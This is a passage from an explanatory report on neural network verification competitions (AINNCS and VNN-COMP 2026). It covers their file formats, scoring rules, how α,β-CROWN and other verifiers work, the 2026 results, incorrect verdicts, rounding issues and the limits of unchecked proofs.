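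AINNCS also lacks a standard file format for its problems. The organisers share the networks in a common format, ONNX, but supply the plants as program code and the properties as plain text. Each team must translate these for its own tool, which can introduce small differences. For example, JuliaReach treats the small bounded disturbance in the unicycle model as an unknown constant, which is an easier problem than a disturbance that varies over time.

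immrax's continuous feedback is a larger difference, and on the single pendulum it reverses the verdict. The pendulum starts at an angle of up to 1.175 and has to be below 1 after half a second. The three other tools proved that it gets there when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds. With continuous feedback, a simulation from the upper corner of the initial set arrives too late. Both verdicts can be correct, but a digital controller works in steps, so the sample-and-hold result is the more relevant one for most real systems.

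It is unclear what immrax found on attitude control, a problem about the rotation of a rigid body. Sasaki and colleagues mark the property as falsified in their results table but write in the text that immrax verified it. Elsewhere they, like the 2025 report, name attitude control as a case where continuous feedback changes the outcome, which supports the table. The problem statement is also confusing, because the system is supposed to avoid an unsafe set but the stated aim is to show that this "does not hold". The submitted results are public and should show what immrax returned, but not which reading of the problem was intended.

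The organisers have done more to make the runs repeatable. Teams submit their tools in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs. *ARCH-COMP26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how the shared system also archives the results. Rerunning a tool shows whether it gives the same answer, but also repeats any mistake in the tool or in its version of the problem. In the falsification category, Khandait and colleagues also use a separate program to check the inputs submitted as counterexamples. That program failed to confirm some results from a tool that evaluates signals only at discrete moments.

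## What has VNN-COMP shown, and how far can its verdicts be trusted?

Teams in VNN-COMP are less likely than those in AINNCS to solve slightly different problems. Both competitions supply the networks as ONNX files, but VNN-COMP also writes every property in a standard format called VNN-LIB. In 2026, ten tools ran on a rented machine with a graphics processor (GPU), and the other three ran on a similarly priced machine with more CPUs instead of a GPU.

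Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format on the vnn-list mailing list in December 2025. Ladner and colleagues explain that version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser and the parsers accepted slightly different files. Unlike version 1.0, version 2.0 can express properties that involve several runs of a network, such as a requirement that raising one input never lowers the output. Four of the six benchmarks in the 2026 "extended" track, which holds the less popular benchmarks, exist only in the new format.

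### Scoring

A tool earns 10 points for each correct verdict and loses 150 for each incorrect one. "Unknown" and timeouts earn nothing, and speed doesn't matter within the time limit. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and a negative total counts as 0. Suppose the best tool solves 90 instances, for 900 points, and another solves 80 but gives an incorrect verdict on one more. The second tool has 800 − 150 = 650 points, which scales to a score of 72.

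The regular track has 24 benchmarks, so the maximum is 2,400. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 in 2026, and it has won every edition since 2021.

Scores from different years aren't comparable. Under the rules in *VNN-COMP 2021 Report* (2021), a counterexample that a simple search could find earned only 1 point, an error lost the tool 100 points, and fast tools received a bonus. A tool with 50 proofs and 50 easy counterexamples would have earned 550 points plus any bonus in 2021, but 1,000 in 2026. The benchmarks also change, and scores are scaled relative to the best tool, so they don't show any progress that all the tools make together.

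### How α,β-CROWN works

α,β-CROWN starts from the straight-line bounds of CROWN. On [−1, 1] there is a choice of lines below ReLU(x), because αx never rises above it for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), slopes α₁ and α₂ give

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x,

which guarantees only that y ≥ −|α₁ − α₂|. Slopes of 1 and 0 give a bound of −1, while equal slopes give 0, the true minimum. α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes throughout the network in small steps, each in the direction that improves the final bound. Neural networks learn by the same gradient method.

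The tool uses β when it splits on a ReLU. If z is the input to that ReLU, one branch adds the constraint z ≥ 0. To use this constraint, the tool subtracts βz, with β ≥ 0, from the quantity it is bounding from below. Wherever z ≥ 0, this can only lower the quantity, so a lower bound on the new expression also holds for the old one. For example, if the quantity is z itself and z lies in [−1, 1], the lower bound without the constraint is −1. With β = 1 the expression becomes z − z = 0, so the bound rises to 0. The tool also tunes β by gradient steps. These calculations are simple enough for a GPU to process many branches at once.

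PyRAT and CORA rely on zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which are like zonotopes except that their factors must also satisfy linear inequalities. A star set can describe one side of a ReLU split exactly, but the tool must solve a linear optimisation problem to find the set's range. NeuralSAT uses techniques from solvers for logical formulas. If it finds that two particular ReLUs can't both be active, it records the conflict and skips every later case that contains it.

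### The 2026 results

The table covers the regular track, which had 3,373 instances. The last column includes "violated" verdicts with a missing or invalid counterexample.

| Tool | Main method | Score | Instances settled | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, splitting | 2,344 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Mixture | 2,279 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,814 | 2,679 | 0 |
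| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search | 1,726 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,150 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 1,056 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, splitting | 1,001 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | Star sets | 985 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no splitting | 665 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | Bounds, splitting | 650 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 451 | 559 | 2 |
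| Agate | Intervals, splitting | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, settled 46%. It runs a simple gradient search for a counterexample, tries CROWN-type bounds, and gives up if neither works.

Verification tools have become much faster on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Early attempts at these 186 instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT now solve all of them within 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needs about two seconds. Faster hardware explains part of the speedup.

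### A verifier written with an AI agent

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The tool combines zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes and exact optimisation with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they call "maybe new". Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer instances than the winner.

Bak and Wehbe also worked on the older tool nnenum, which came eleventh. Comparing it with Vibecheck isn't quite fair, since nnenum ran without a GPU and on about half as many benchmarks. But most of the methods in Vibecheck were already public, so its result suggests that turning published methods into a competitive verifier no longer takes years of programming.

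A small bug in a verifier can produce false proofs, so it matters whether anyone can trust code written this way. Vibecheck gave the right answer on all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, where the answers are known in advance. It also did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any regular benchmark, and a tool with badly broken bounds probably would have. This is decent evidence that its proofs are sound, though it can't rule out rarer bugs.

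### What went wrong in the incorrect verdicts?

Most of the errors seem to be correct verdicts backed by faulty counterexamples. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples. The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. Of its 955 penalties, 661 came from SafeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. In that benchmark, 662 properties really are violated.

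The bug probably doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties. Agate received 15 on a power-grid benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties. If those proofs are right, at most seven properties are violated, so at least eight of Agate's verdicts were wrong.

NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the SafeNLP benchmark, and nnenum received 54 of its 58 there. Even SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples in this benchmark, so NeuralSAT probably did not miss 86 of them and declare the properties proved. Invalid counterexamples are a more likely cause. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on all 94 penalized instances, it would have scored about 1,866 and taken third place from PyRAT.

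α,β-CROWN made its one error on SoundnessBench, on an instance that no other tool decided. Nobody had a valid counterexample that could have refuted a proof, so the error was almost certainly an invalid counterexample. It left α,β-CROWN with 440 points on that benchmark against Vibecheck's 530, although α,β-CROWN had solved six more instances.

### Rounding errors

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A network whose output lies right at a limit can therefore satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another that adds the numbers in a different order.

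*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers can't certify the software that runs a network. It provides 912 verification problems written in C that include floating-point rounding, and uses them to test eight general software verifiers. PyRAT, a VNN-COMP entrant, accounts for rounding when it runs on CPUs, but in 2026 it ran on a GPU machine.

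Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance. This could make a true property count as violated, so one tool could earn points for proving it and another for refuting it.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the same software. If that output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample takes precedence over any proof. If it misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets full points, but tools that proved the property also keep theirs.

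Contradictory verdicts can therefore still earn points, and this seems to have happened in the extended track. On its cruise-control benchmark, which has 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. The 34 proofs plus either tool's 17 counterexamples make 51, so at least one instance was counted as both proved and violated.

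### Proofs that nobody checks

The organisers have no comparable check for proofs. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The penalty for an error equals the points for 15 correct verdicts, so guessing raises a tool's score on average if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

SobolBox bases its "proved" verdicts on sampling, which makes them unsound, yet it received credit for 204 of them and full marks on two benchmarks. Sound tools proved as many properties on those two benchmarks, so SobolBox's verdicts there were probably right. But on a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. NNV and n2v also include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees, and the scores don't separate these from proofs.

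ACT's result on vision transformers, a type of image classifier, is harder to interpret. ACT received credit for proving all 200 properties, at about one second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111, with a limit of 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and had removed images for which a search found a counterexample. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound tools.

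ACT may have a much better method for these networks. But it proved only 35 properties on a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it made ten errors elsewhere. Someone should confirm the 200 proofs independently before anyone relies on them. Those proofs also account for most of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum.

SoundnessBench tests for false proofs directly. Its designers, also from the α,β-CROWN team, planted counterexamples that the usual gradient search tends to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none. PyRAT and CORA received no penalties, so they left the remaining instances undecided instead of claiming proofs. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, which may well reflect false proofs because the counterexamples are so hard to find. The benchmark contains only two networks with standard layers,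 so a good result is weak evidence of how well a tool handles more complicated ones.

The more thorough solution is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Part of this is easy. Suppose a branch could contain a counterexample only if x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2. Adding the two inequalities gives the contradiction x + 2 ≤ x + 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any set of linear inequalities without a solution has a weighted sum that is contradictory in this way. The verifier can output the weights, and the checker only has to multiply and add to confirm the contradiction.

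Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker along these lines for proofs from the verifier Marabou, which did not enter in 2026. The NeuralSAT team has also published on generating and checking proofs. But a branch-and-bound proof needs a certificate for every final branch, so it can become very long. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### What does 94% mean?

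The SafeNLP benchmark makes up almost a third of all instances, and α,β-CROWN solved every SafeNLP instance. Without SafeNLP, the share of instances solved falls from 94% to 91% for α,β-CROWN and from 46% to 32% for SuperSimple. Of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 199 come from six image classifier benchmarks.

The winner's team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. Those seven didn't decide first place, because α,β-CROWN got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 and scored slightly less than Vibecheck on its team's benchmarks. They may have widened its lead over the remaining tools. PyRAT averaged 84 points on the 17 but 54 on the seven. One of the seven concerns the stability of a drone controller, and only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything on it.

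Proposers often adapt networks to what the tools can handle. The vision transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The object-detection benchmark replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. But proposers also removed the properties that plain CROWN could prove from several image benchmarks, so the remaining properties are harder than a random sample.

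A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. When the allowed changes are small, the inputs to many ReLUs keep the same sign for every allowed image, even in a huge network. Each of these ReLUs behaves like a linear function, so the tool never has to consider its two cases separately.

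The Relusplitter benchmark makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that it computes the same outputs but more of its ReLUs change sign. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances, while SuperSimple solved 52. Kaulen's Challenging Certified Training benchmark was harder. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of its 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, and no other tool more than 20. In the trial from which Kaulen drew these instances, the most accurate network classified 85% of the test images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 60% of the images and timed out on another 14%.

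Tuning raises the results too. NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark, although NeuralSAT runs without such tuning. On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask proposers to generate their instances from a random seed. The organisers can then draw new instances, but developers can still tune a tool to the benchmark as a whole. Someone who runs these tools on a new network with default settings would probably settle fewer than 94% of similar properties.
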